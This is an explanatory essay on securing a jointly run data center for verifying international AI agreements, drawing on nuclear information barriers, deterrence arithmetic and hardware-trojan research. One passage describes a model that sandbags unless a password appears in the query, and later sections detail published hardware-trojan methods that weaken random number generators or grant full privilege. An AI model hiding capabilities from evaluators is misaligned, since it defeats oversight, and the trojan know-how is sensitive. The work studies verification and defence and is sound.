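# Can a neutral AI verification data center be made secure? The unsolved problems and the case for air-gapped operation

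## What is a neutral verification data center, and what would it do?

A neutral verification data center is a proposed facility in which rival states could check one another's use of artificial intelligence (AI) without learning one another's secrets. The rivals would build, inspect and guard it together. It would supply evidence of whether states were complying with an international agreement, such as a ban on models above a certain size or a rule that states may run only models that have passed agreed safety tests.

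Such agreements mostly restrict computation, which is hard to observe from outside. Satellites can find a large data center, and its electricity use roughly indicates its scale, but neither shows whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Settling that would require the records the owner least wants to hand over, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run), the training data, the code, and the logs of questions from users who may include armies or intelligence services.

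Arms control negotiators have faced this difficulty before. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, call it the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less safe. Their example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, partly because effective inspection would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. Human inspectors worked better for the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up in 1987, after long bargaining over what the inspectors could look at. In a data center, an inspector can count racks and trace cables without learning much that is secret, but this does not reveal what the machines compute. To find that out, a person or a machine has to read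 the data, and the parties can erase only the machine's memory afterwards.

### The basic concepts

The *prover* is the party whose AI activity is under scrutiny and whose secrets enter the facility. The *verifier* is the party that wants proof that the prover followed the rules. In a treaty between two AI powers, each state would play both roles, so each would want the facility to check the other's data strictly while keeping its own data secret.

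The scheme relies on a common cryptographic tool, the *hash*. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a different string, and with a sound modern function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same string. A hash that the prover hands over therefore works as a *commitment* to a particular file without revealing its contents. If the prover later produces the file, a computer can hash it again and check whether the two strings match.

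A match proves that the file has not changed since the commitment, but not that it accurately records what the chips did. To check that, the facility needs *re-execution*, which means running a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result.

Three more terms concern security. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside. A party's *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software its security depends on. Engineers try to keep it small because an enemy may have altered any component they add. *Security Level 5*, or SL5, is the highest grade of protection for AI models on a scale from the research institute RAND, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Drawing on RAND's work, Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few institutions, if any, could hold out against a sustained attack by such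 a state.

### Two data centers

In the scheme of Harack and colleagues, the prover trains and runs models in its own data center, on its own territory, and the checks happen in a separate neutral facility. Inspectors from both sides confirm what hardware each site holds and how it is wired, and sensors then monitor both sites for tampering. Each site also has what the report calls a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. Both parties see the commitments from the prover's data center and the verdicts from the neutral one, but the prover's data and the verifier's tests stay private.

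"Neutral" mainly means that neither party controls the facility alone. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both parties agreed, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory devices if someone attacked the building. A host country close to neither side would add some reassurance.

States could also divide the work differently. They could train their models inside neutral data centers from the start, so they would not have to transfer data to a separate site, but a state that left the agreement might then lose its chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead puts the auditing room inside the prover's own site, so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. The paper describes the steps of a check in more detail than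 the Oxford report does, and most of them would work equally well in a neutral data center.

The commitments can come from two kinds of equipment. The first is AI chips with confidential computing, which many recent chips offer. These chips run code in a protected area and sign a statement, or attestation, of what code is running. States could use this quickly, but the manufacturers built it for commercial customers, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The second is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, in this case so that the traffic can be hashed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing taps on every link between a data center's chips and the outside world.

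A cautious verifier could ask for both mechanisms. Harack and colleagues calculate that if a cheater has a 20 percent chance of defeating one and a 5 percent chance of defeating the other, the chance of defeating both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. This holds only if the two mechanisms fail independently, which is a generous assumption when one determined state is trying to defeat both.

### One check from start to finish

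Suppose the agreement permits only approved models and forbids certain uses of them. A user sends a question to a model in the prover's data center. In Cankaya's design, the question arrives over a cable with a tap on it. The tap receives the question in the same stream of bytes as file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' traffic, and it hashes that stream in groups of packets. The model's answer leaves over the same cable, and the tap hashes it too.

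The hashes then travel to the verifier over an optical fiber, which splits on the way to give the prover an identical copy. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Each side records the arrival time itself, because a timestamp from the tap could hide a message in its last digits. The prover stores the readable data and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each piece of work. This happens continuously, whether or not anyone ever asks about that particular question.

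Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the commitments at random. A small sample is enough, since Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 picks have a 96 percent chance of exposing a prover that misreported one record in a thousand. The prover must then produce the data behind each chosen hash, the manifest entries, and everything needed for a rerun, including the model and its settings. In the two-data-center scheme, these go to the neutral facility. If the facility has an air gap, couriers could bring the encrypted files and deliver the decryption keys separately.

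Inside, computers hash the delivered data and compare the result with the commitments. If they match, the computers reassemble the question and the answer from the raw bytes, run the declared model on the question again and check for the same answer. This rerun tests whether the declared model produced the recorded data. Without it, a prover could send fragments of a secretly trained model over the cable, label them as a chatbot's replies and commit to every byte correctly. The rerun would reveal this because the declared model would not produce those bytes.

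The facility then runs the agreed tests. For a conversation, it checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the exchange shows a forbidden use. For training, Harack and colleagues propose that the facility check the training plan (the data, algorithms and settings), recompute parts of the run to confirm that this plan produced this model, and then test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

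The verdict that leaves the building should reveal as little as possible. Cankaya suggests releasing only the hashes of the checked items if the facility finds no problems, and pointing to the hashes of the suspicious data if it does. Finally, the facility deletes the prover's data in a way that both parties can confirm.

Some checks will end early. A prover that cannot produce the data, or produces data that do not match the hash, has failed. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the parties' own computers disagree about the verdict, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement needs to be investigated. Cankaya observes that a mismatch does not reveal its cause, since a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory can look just like attempted fraud. A verifier will soon wreck the agreement if it treats every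 fault as cheating, but it cannot excuse every fault either, because a cheating prover could then blame any mismatch on a fault. The working paper leaves the parties to agree on a procedure for telling faults from cheating.

### Why the verifier has secrets too

The facility must protect some of the verifier's information as well as the prover's data. Harack gives two reasons. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. And a prover that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass them without otherwise changing it.

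Keeping the test questions secret does not defeat every trick. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs poorly unless the query contains a password. It would look harmless on almost any set of questions, even secret ones. Finding the password may mean examining the training code and data, so the verifier needs access to more of the prover's secrets than the model alone.

The prover has reason to worry about secret tests, because they can also be used for espionage. In the report's example, the verifier tests whether a military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern, and the result reveals a weakness in the prover's forces. A single result reveals little, but a long series of well-chosen tests could reveal a lot about how the prover builds its models. The report therefore recommends that both sides be able to inspect the facility's machinery and the code that runs the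 tests, while the content of the tests stays hidden. The prover may refuse a test that looks improper, though refusing will itself arouse suspicion.

The report suggests having assessors from neutral states check the hidden content, or using public programs to examine secret tests for signs of a second purpose. It also notes that a skilled adversary could study the public programs and design around them, and it does not offer a full solution. This seems to be one of the weaker points of the scheme, and better physical security would not fix it.

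Mutual secrecy already works on a small scale between friendly parties. Harack reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. A neutral facility has to remain secure even when a participant is a hostile state whose intelligence service is attacking the hardware, which was not the case in this demonstration.

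### What a clean verdict would leave open

The facility can check only what the prover's monitored machines have committed to. A secret data center makes no commitments, so even a carefully run facility could not detect it. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from the scope of their design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns security devices attached to AI chips, describes the same limit for data centers without such devices.

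States would have to find hidden sites through satellites, intelligence services, and records of chip sales and electricity supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore treats the auditing of declared training runs as one part of a wider regime, which begins by gathering AI chips into monitored facilities. Because the supply of chips is finite, each chip that the parties account for leaves fewer for secret work. But even if a perfect system covered 80 percent of a state's computing hardware, its rivals would have to decide whether to accept the risk from the other 20 percent.

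Coverage matters just as much within a declared data center. To show that a forbidden computation did not take place there, the prover has to account for nearly everything that did. A tap on the outer cables cannot provide a full account, because it records only what crosses the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues say their own device would stop the prover from getting the results of a secret computation out, but would not directly prevent the computation. The device can keep the results inside only if the prover has no other way to get them out, such as a hidden transmitter or an engineer who carries them. Even on the tapped cable, a prover might hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like noise.

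The data center could check only rules that the parties can express as tests on digital data. Models that use the internet while they work pose a problem that Harack and colleagues think may have no solution, because such models can send and receive data as part of their normal activity. Checks after the fact can also come too late, since a forbidden model may be complete before anyone examines how it was trained. A clean verdict would mean only that the sampled work on the declared machines matched the prover's description and passed the tests. It would not prove compliance, but it would give a state far more information about a rival's AI program than any state can now get with the rival's consent.

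### The open problems

No neutral verification data center exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that rerunning AI work in a trusted data center would first require creating one, which might take years of collaboration. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint American and Chinese paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) were still exploring what cooperation on verification could and could not achieve. Harack and colleagues thought that construction could begin immediately, but they said the main technical barrier was a set of security problems that have no publicly known robust solution and that mutual inspection would make harder to solve.

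They also proposed that the parties could reduce the danger by largely or fully air-gapping the facility, together with the tools and staff that continuously verify its integrity. A facility that only runs checks has little need for a live connection to the outside world. In the same report, however, they doubt whether anyone could reliably monitor such a facility, because monitoring requires information to come out.

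Seven unsolved problems make such a data center hard to secure. Neither side can establish that an advanced chip is free of hidden malicious circuits. Builders could hide transmitters or sensors in the structure before the first computer arrives. If each party brings its own trusted computers to check the other's, the parties must connect them in a way that allows them to compare results without leaking secrets. AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice, so it is hard to tell an honest rerun from a false one. Electronics behind an air gap still emit radio waves, heat and sound, any of which may carry data out. Models, tests, spare parts and verdicts have to cross the gap, and each crossing gives an attacker an opportunity. Long after both parties have approved the facility, they will still need evidence that nobody has altered it.

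## Why is the facility harder to secure when two rivals must both trust it?

An ordinary secure data center has one owner, who can deal with most of these problems alone. The owner chooses the suppliers, vets the staff, keeps the floor plan secret, and can open or discard any server that looks suspicious. The enemies are outside, apart from the occasional spy on the staff, and the owner never has to convince them that the building is secure.

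A neutral verification data center has to give its potential attackers access to the building. The agreement allows engineers from both states to examine the machines, read the wiring plans and watch the repairs. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all of its country's companies to break the rules undetected, that the verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal the prover's secrets, and that each has the strongest cyberattack capabilities in the world. The verification equipment therefore has to be as secure as the data center it monitors and also resist attacks by both parties.

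### Two opposed demands

The prover wants proof that nothing leaks except the agreed verdict, and the verifier wants proof that the verdict is true. Nuclear arms control has the same two demands. In *certification*, the host, who owns the warheads, makes sure that a measuring device will not reveal secrets. In *authentication*, the inspector gains confidence that its results are true. In a data center, the prover is in the host's position and the verifier is in the inspector's.

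*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that either demand is fairly easy to meet alone. A sealed box with no output protects every secret, and a box that shows the inspector everything leaves little room for a false verdict. It is harder to build one box that protects the secrets and also gives the inspector a verdict they can trust.

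Suppose the verifier's computer finishes a check and sends the word "pass" out of the building over an optical fiber. The prover fears that the computer has hidden stolen data in the timing of the message or in tiny variations of the light, so the prover installs a filter that reads the message and sends out a fresh copy at a time the prover chooses. The filter removes the hidden signals, but the prover now controls the last device that handles the verdict and could change "fail" to "pass." Cankaya, who proposes such a filter, says the trust problem "inverts" and adds a fiber that returns a copy of the outgoing message to the verifier's computer for comparison.

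A measure that helps the verifier can hurt the prover. A verifier that doubted a result would want to take the computer home and dismantle it, but the computer may still contain some of the prover's secrets. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, rules out taking a device away for laboratory tests once it has measured a secret item. The verifier can therefore examine the machine thoroughly only before it processes the prover's secrets.

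The parties' interests overlap. Most of the design principles that MacArthur and colleagues list, such as simplicity, modular construction and full documentation, help both the host and the inspector. But someone must still be the last to handle the machine, however simple it is.

### Why taking turns to inspect fails

Suppose the prover inspects a server and finds nothing wrong, and the verifier then inspects it privately. The prover no longer knows whether the server is clean, because the verifier could have added a transmitter. If the prover inspects it again, the verifier has to worry that the prover altered the program that produces the verdicts. More rounds do not help, because one party always inspects last. Inspecting the server together would remove some of the suspicion, but MacArthur and colleagues expect both parties to insist on having the last private inspection.

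The proposed solution is random selection. The parties design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for use and takes one or more others home to disassemble. The inspector never handles the working copy alone, so the host's certification still holds. The host cannot know in advance which copies the inspector will disassemble.

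The protection depends on how many copies the inspector takes home to test. Suppose the inspector randomly picks one of ten copies to use and four others to take home, and the laboratory always recognizes a doctored copy. A cheating host succeeds only if the working copy is doctored and all four laboratory copies are clean. Its chance is 10 percent if it doctors one copy and 2/10 × 70/126, or about 11 percent, if it doctors two. Doctoring more than two lowers the chance. If the inspector takes only one copy home, the host can doctor five and succeed about 28 percent of the time.

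The laboratory will not always recognize a doctored copy. Tolk warns of the "hidden switch," a feature that makes a device behave correctly in tests and falsely in real use. Ordinary performance tests will not reveal the switch, so the laboratory has to find the altered part, which is much harder in a modern chip than in a simple circuit. Each side also has to guard its chosen copies against substitution, and the inspector has to do so inside the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues concede that specialists often invoke random selection without understanding well how it works in practice.

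The two parties could choose servers, cables and sensors at random before any secrets enter the building, though nobody will build ten data centers so that they can choose a whole facility that way. After that, whoever makes a repair becomes the last person to handle the equipment and has a chance to tamper with it.

Mutual inspection also makes it easier to rehearse an attack. MacArthur and colleagues want documentation so complete that an independent party could replicate the device, and they would give each side an identical reference copy. The inspector needs this openness to trust the device, but it also gives a hostile state everything it needs to build a replica at home, where it can fail repeatedly without being detected. Cankaya expects attackers to try only methods that have worked reliably on a replica. Outsiders attacking an ordinary data center have to guess much of what is inside.

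The defenders have some advantages too. They can invite independent experts to attack a public copy, then fix the flaws those experts find. Attackers cannot learn from a replica which day the inspectors will come or which machines they will open. Even a rehearsed attack has to get past every layer of defense at once, each time the attacker uses it.

### What nuclear arms control achieved

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on the same problem since about 1990. A warhead gives off radiation that can identify it, but a detailed measurement of that radiation also reveals the design. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the object and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". Some barriers test for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a *template*, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept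 as genuine.

One of the earliest was CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), which Brookhaven National Laboratory built in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a computer with a single custom circuit board and no operating system. Its program was on a removable memory card. The inspector supplied a second card containing error-detection codes, and the machine checked each word of the program against those codes before running it, stopping if a word did not match. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), CIVET verified warheads and warhead components in several American exercises and demonstrations.

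A Russian team then studied the design, making CIVET one of the few barriers that the other side's experts evaluated in detail. They praised the simple hardware, the documentation and the absence of an operating system. They also worked through ways to cheat, including memory chips disguised as capacitors and a radioactive label that would trigger a false result. They suggested measuring the voltage in the circuits with the power off to find concealed batteries. One gap they identified was in the software. The American programmers had used commercial compilers and libraries for which the Russians had no description, so a machine built for inspection still depended on code that the inspecting side could not examine.

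Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) divided the work between two computers inside a welded steel case. A "red" computer handled the secret measurement and a "black" one dealt with the operator (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*). A steel plate separated the two computers, which communicated by flashes of light through pinholes. Apart from a few exchanges of keys and hashes before the measurement, they could send each other only numbered messages from a fixed list, so no single fault could release the secret.

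TRIS gave the inspector two main checks. A scanner mapped the random crystal patterns in the welds, which identified the case and would expose a hole someone had drilled and repaired. The inspector could also type in a number, have the device hash its own software together with that number, and compare the result with that of an identical device the inspector trusted. The second check has a weakness because the device being inspected does the hashing, so a dishonest processor might store a clean copy of the software to hash while running something else.

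Seager and colleagues considered protecting secrets the more important demand, so they concluded that the host had to supply the equipment. Under the earlier missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, inspectors had brought their own radiation detectors (Seager 2007, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*). The change made it easier for the host to protect its secrets but much harder for the inspector to trust the equipment.

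Later versions of TRIS tried to make up for this. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) reports that the original had a commercial signal analyzer outside its sealed case and a programmable chip whose contents the software check did not cover. In the new version, the analyzer is inside the case and the check covers the chip. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia version that is easier to inspect, with the two computers in separate cases and the circuit boards arranged so that inspectors can X-ray them.

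Demonstrations between the United States and Russia met the host's demand more fully than the inspector's. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes a device that the United States showed to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. It tested six properties of plutonium, and the demonstration included an American weapon component. If anyone opened the shielding, a safety circuit cut the power and erased the measurements. American officials certified the device, but the project's work on authentication went only as far as documenting the device as if Russia were going to authenticate it. In 2009, Russia demonstrated a device that it had built to a joint design and certified for its own site.

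Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) shows how such tests can look to an inspector. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor, recalls that American hosts in the early 2000s showed Russian visitors a green light as confirmation that some weapon components were real. One visitor replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green light and a battery.

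A later American design tried ordinary commercial equipment, including the Windows operating system. According to White, the reasoning was that a company selling worldwide is less likely to have sabotaged its products for one treaty, especially if the parties buy them anonymously. But commercial products have many functions that the device does not need, and their makers rarely publish the full design. This made the device harder to authenticate, though it was easier to build. A verification data center would have the same problem on a much larger scale, since its AI chips would also be commercial products.

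Moritz Kütt and Glaser (2019) took the opposite approach in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. They built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit. It is also implausible that anyone sabotaged the chip forty years ago to defeat a device nobody had yet imagined.

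Kütt and Glaser's device sorts the radiation it detects into 12 energy bands and compares the count in each band, M, with the template's count for that band, T. It calculates (M − T)²/T for each band and adds up the 12 results. A large total means the object does not match the template. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little cesium added, and the totals for the two sets did not overlap. At the radiation levels they expect in an inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes.

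This test used laboratory sources rather than warheads, and Kütt and Glaser had not yet developed a way to confirm that a particular 6502 was genuine. For AI, the larger obstacle is speed. A 6502 runs at about one million cycles per second, which is too slow to rerun a modern language model in any useful time. A device almost as simple might compare two hashes or open a gate when two computers agree, but the computers that do the reruns will be among the most complicated machines made.

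Other physicists tried to avoid electronics in the sensitive part of the measurement. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, as described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles that form the complement of the warhead's neutron image. The parties then send neutrons through the object and onto the same detectors. If the object matches, every detector ends up with the same expected number of bubbles, about 1,200 in the experiment. The inspector then sees a flat pattern with some random noise, which contains no information about the design.

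The inspector randomly assigns detectors to objects to keep the host from pairing a fake warhead with a matching fake preload. Suppose there are ten objects, one of them a trusted reference warhead, and the host has replaced the other nine with fakes and prepared nine fake preloads. The one honest preload has a 1 in 10 chance of landing on the reference warhead, in which case everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test in this example misses at most 10 percent of the time. The host's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and repeating the test lowers it. Philippe and colleagues think that even a 0.19 chance might be low enough to deter a host.

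In tests with arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes, the method passed the genuine arrangement, clearly detected three altered ones and gave a weaker signal for a fourth, in which aluminum had replaced one steel cube. A real inspection would also require at least one warhead that the inspector already believed to be genuine, perhaps one from a missile the inspector had picked.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues) proposed a physical counterpart to a hash that scrambles the measurement before any electronics record it. MIT News reported that in simulations, two 21-second measurements exposed a set of hoax warheads with a probability above 99.9 percent. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) tested the idea in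 the laboratory, and *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a version using neutrons was feasible.

None of these systems has been generally accepted. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a system that hosts would allow to measure secret objects and that also gave inspectors high confidence in the result. That confidence may require access to the device afterward. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Politics probably contributed too. Kütt and Glaser hoped to have a device ready for the "next window of opportunity" for deep cuts in arsenals, which suggests that no such treaty was close. An imminent treaty might have pushed governments to accept an imperfect system.

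The physical methods do not easily solve the problem for AI, because the thing to check is itself a computation. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, would come closest to a solution, and Cankaya treats them as a replacement for the secure room if they mature. Digital data have a great advantage over warheads because the parties can copy them exactly. Each side can then check the same data on a computer it trusts, so the facility may not need one device that both trust, although the verifier's computer would then hold the prover's secrets. This difference is a good reason not to treat the nuclear record as proof that an AI facility must fail.

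### Is it enough to deter cheating?

The facility may not need to make every attack impossible. Cryptographers have a model for such cases in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009), which studies how parties who distrust one another can compute a joint result from private data. Earlier work mostly assumed either that participants would follow the rules or that they might do anything. The paper added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but afraid of being caught. According to Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, a protocol designed for this adversary guarantees a minimum chance of catching any cheater, called the deterrence factor, and is much more efficient than one that has to withstand an attacker who will do anything.

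Cankaya applies this to verification. Let p be the chance of detection, C the cheater's loss if caught, and G the expected gain from cheating. Cheating is not worthwhile if p × C is greater than G. The loss might include sanctions, the end of the agreement and a rival that resumes the AI race at full speed.

Suppose a state would gain 10 units from a forbidden training run and lose 100 if caught. To deter it, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 percent. If the run required one act of deception with a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected loss would be only 5 units and cheating would be worthwhile. But if the state had to falsify 20 separate records, each with a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance of being caught at least once would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The expected loss would then be 64 units, far more than the gain. This deterrent works because a covert state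 has to avoid detection every time. A state that does not care about being caught can keep attacking until something works.

The 64 percent figure again holds only if the risks are independent. If an attack that a state has perfected on a replica fools the detector on the first attempt, it will probably fool the same detector on the twentieth, and the overall chance of detection could stay near 5 percent. Nobody can prove the deterrence factor for a building full of hardware, as mathematicians can for a cryptographic protocol, so the defenders have to estimate it without knowing the attacker's best method.

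Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If the cheater could pass off nine out of ten detections as technical faults, the expected penalty in the example would fall from 64 units to 6.4, and cheating would be worthwhile again. *Calling out cheaters* addresses a related weakness in the original model, in which the victim may know that the other party cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. The paper's protocol gives the victim a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Signed commitments could provide similar evidence if a prover falsified its records, but an unexplained radio signal would be much harder to attribute to anyone.

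The argument is weakest for theft. A state that steals the weights of a leading model keeps them even if its rival discovers the theft the next day. If the weights are worth 200 units and the penalty is 100, even certain detection (p = 1) does not deter the thief. The thief also needs to succeed only once. If the stolen model makes the thief stronger, the victim may find it harder to impose the penalty at all. The same reasoning applies to a forbidden model finished before the verifier discovers it, but there the verifier at least has a chance to catch the work while it is under way.

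Deterrence therefore does more for the verifier than for the prover. Random checks can make a long series of false records too risky to attempt, but they cannot undo the theft of a secret. The prover needs barriers that work the first time, or that slow a theft enough for it to be detected and stopped. At 1,000 bits per second, one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit decryption key would take a quarter of a second. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

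## Can two rivals trust the same chips?

All the protections described so far run on chips. If one side has altered the chips, the encryption may be weak and the reruns may give false results, and inspecting the software would not reveal the alteration. The 1970s processor used in arms control is far too slow for those reruns, so the facility will need advanced chips.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that both states need confidence that none of the many companies involved in producing the chips, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, has introduced a vulnerability. Most organizations can ignore this danger because few of their enemies could plant a flaw in a chip, but the states that would sign an AI treaty are among those that could. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear what would give both sides enough confidence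 in the hardware.

### Why nobody can fully check a finished chip

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. It might leak data, switch off a protection or give a wrong result when a certain input arrives. To find it, an inspector has to pick out a few wrong parts among billions. *Researchers show concept of hardware Trojan on Ivy Bridge* (De Maesschalck, 2013) gives a count of about 1.4 billion transistors (the switches that make up a chip) for an Intel processor of that time, and current AI chips have many times more.

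Nobody can rule out a trojan by testing the chip from outside. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10²² years, so testing will almost certainly miss a trojan that reacts to one particular pair.

Inspectors who open the chip need its intended layout to compare with what they find. AI chip makers keep their layouts secret, and an American company is unlikely to want to give them to inspectors from a country trying to build rival chips. Even the full layout would not help much if the designer had put the flaw in the layout itself, because the finished chip would match it.

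Manufacturing adds more people to trust. A company like Nvidia sends its layout as a digital file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced chips, this is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Other companies, some in other countries, supply the memory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single employee with access to the files could make a change, and the normal production process would then carry it out. A hacker who intercepted the file on its way to the foundry could do the same.

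The most dependable way to look inside a chip destroys it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes how a laboratory removes the package, polishes or etches away one layer at a time, and photographs each layer with a high-resolution microscope. This is slow and expensive. X-rays can leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that detailed X-ray methods so far need a particle accelerator, and other non-destructive methods show too little detail.

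*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) tries a gentler method, in which software searches images of a chip's magnetic field for signs of a trojan. The paper leaves out trojans that work by changing the chemical makeup of the silicon. Chips also have built-in self-tests, but whoever alters a chip at the factory can alter its test circuit too.

### Trojans that inspection missed

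Manufacturers *dope* silicon by adding traces of other elements to control how each region conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) showed that changing the doping of a few existing transistors is enough to make a trojan, without adding circuits or moving wires. The altered chip therefore looks correct on all its wiring layers, even when compared with a chip the inspector knows to be genuine.

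The earlier version of *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* describes tests on two designs. One was part of an encryption circuit protected against side-channel attacks. The other came from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which supplies the numbers that programs turn into encryption keys. The altered generator still seemed to produce 128 random bits, but an attacker who knew about the change had far fewer to guess. De Maesschalck puts the number at 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

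According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, the altered random number generator passed its self-test and the randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute. *Two Countermeasures* reports that the change affected only 4 of the 32 transistors in each of a small number of storage circuits.

Dorschel and colleagues mention electron microscope methods that can show changes in doping, but they expect that getting uniformly good images of a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult.

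Dorschel and colleagues' own study concerns a different kind of change. Engineers assemble most digital chips from *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple operation. The study used published electron microscope images of four chips, made on processes from 90 nanometers down to the more modern 28, to test which cells an inspector could tell apart. It compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. In the 28-nanometer chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had matching patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometer chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometer chip had none, though some pairs came close. Many of the look-alikes had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it.

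The team then used such pairs to put a trojan into Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer one, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secrets in protected memory. The team completed the layouts and simulated the circuits but did not manufacture the chips. The image collection already contained nearly all the cells involved, so they could judge what an inspector would have seen. They concluded that the swaps would have gone unnoticed.

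This trojan is easier to catch by other means. A test in which an ordinary program tries to read protected memory would expose it immediately, and a version that waited for a secret trigger would need many more swaps. Designers can also avoid the look-alike cells with little overhead. But the study covers only attackers who swap cells from the same library. If a foundry can change anything, Dorschel and colleagues think no defense is practical.

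AI chips are made with much newer processes than these four chips. The 28-nanometer chip had the most look-alikes of the four, which is a bad sign for newer chips, but the 40-nanometer chip had fewer close matches than the older ones. Four chips are too few to predict what an inspector would find in a current accelerator.

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful trojan would go undetected. In a neutral data center, both sides would have a use for one. The verifier's intelligence service could use a trojan that weakens the random number generator to decrypt the prover's files. The prover would gain more from one that makes the processor ignore privileges, since a program hidden in the prover's data might then reach the code that writes the verdict.

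### What the two sides could use instead

Any replacement has to compete with very fast chips. VentureBeat lists Nvidia's Blackwell at 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second, and its successor Rubin at 50. Both figures are for calculations with short, 4-bit numbers, which AI models can use when they answer questions.

**Open designs.** If a chip's full design is public, both sides can search it for flaws and compare a dismantled chip against it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists several projects that produce open designs for security chips, including OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, some of whose work has reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. An open design does not show that the factory followed it, as the Ibex trojan illustrates.

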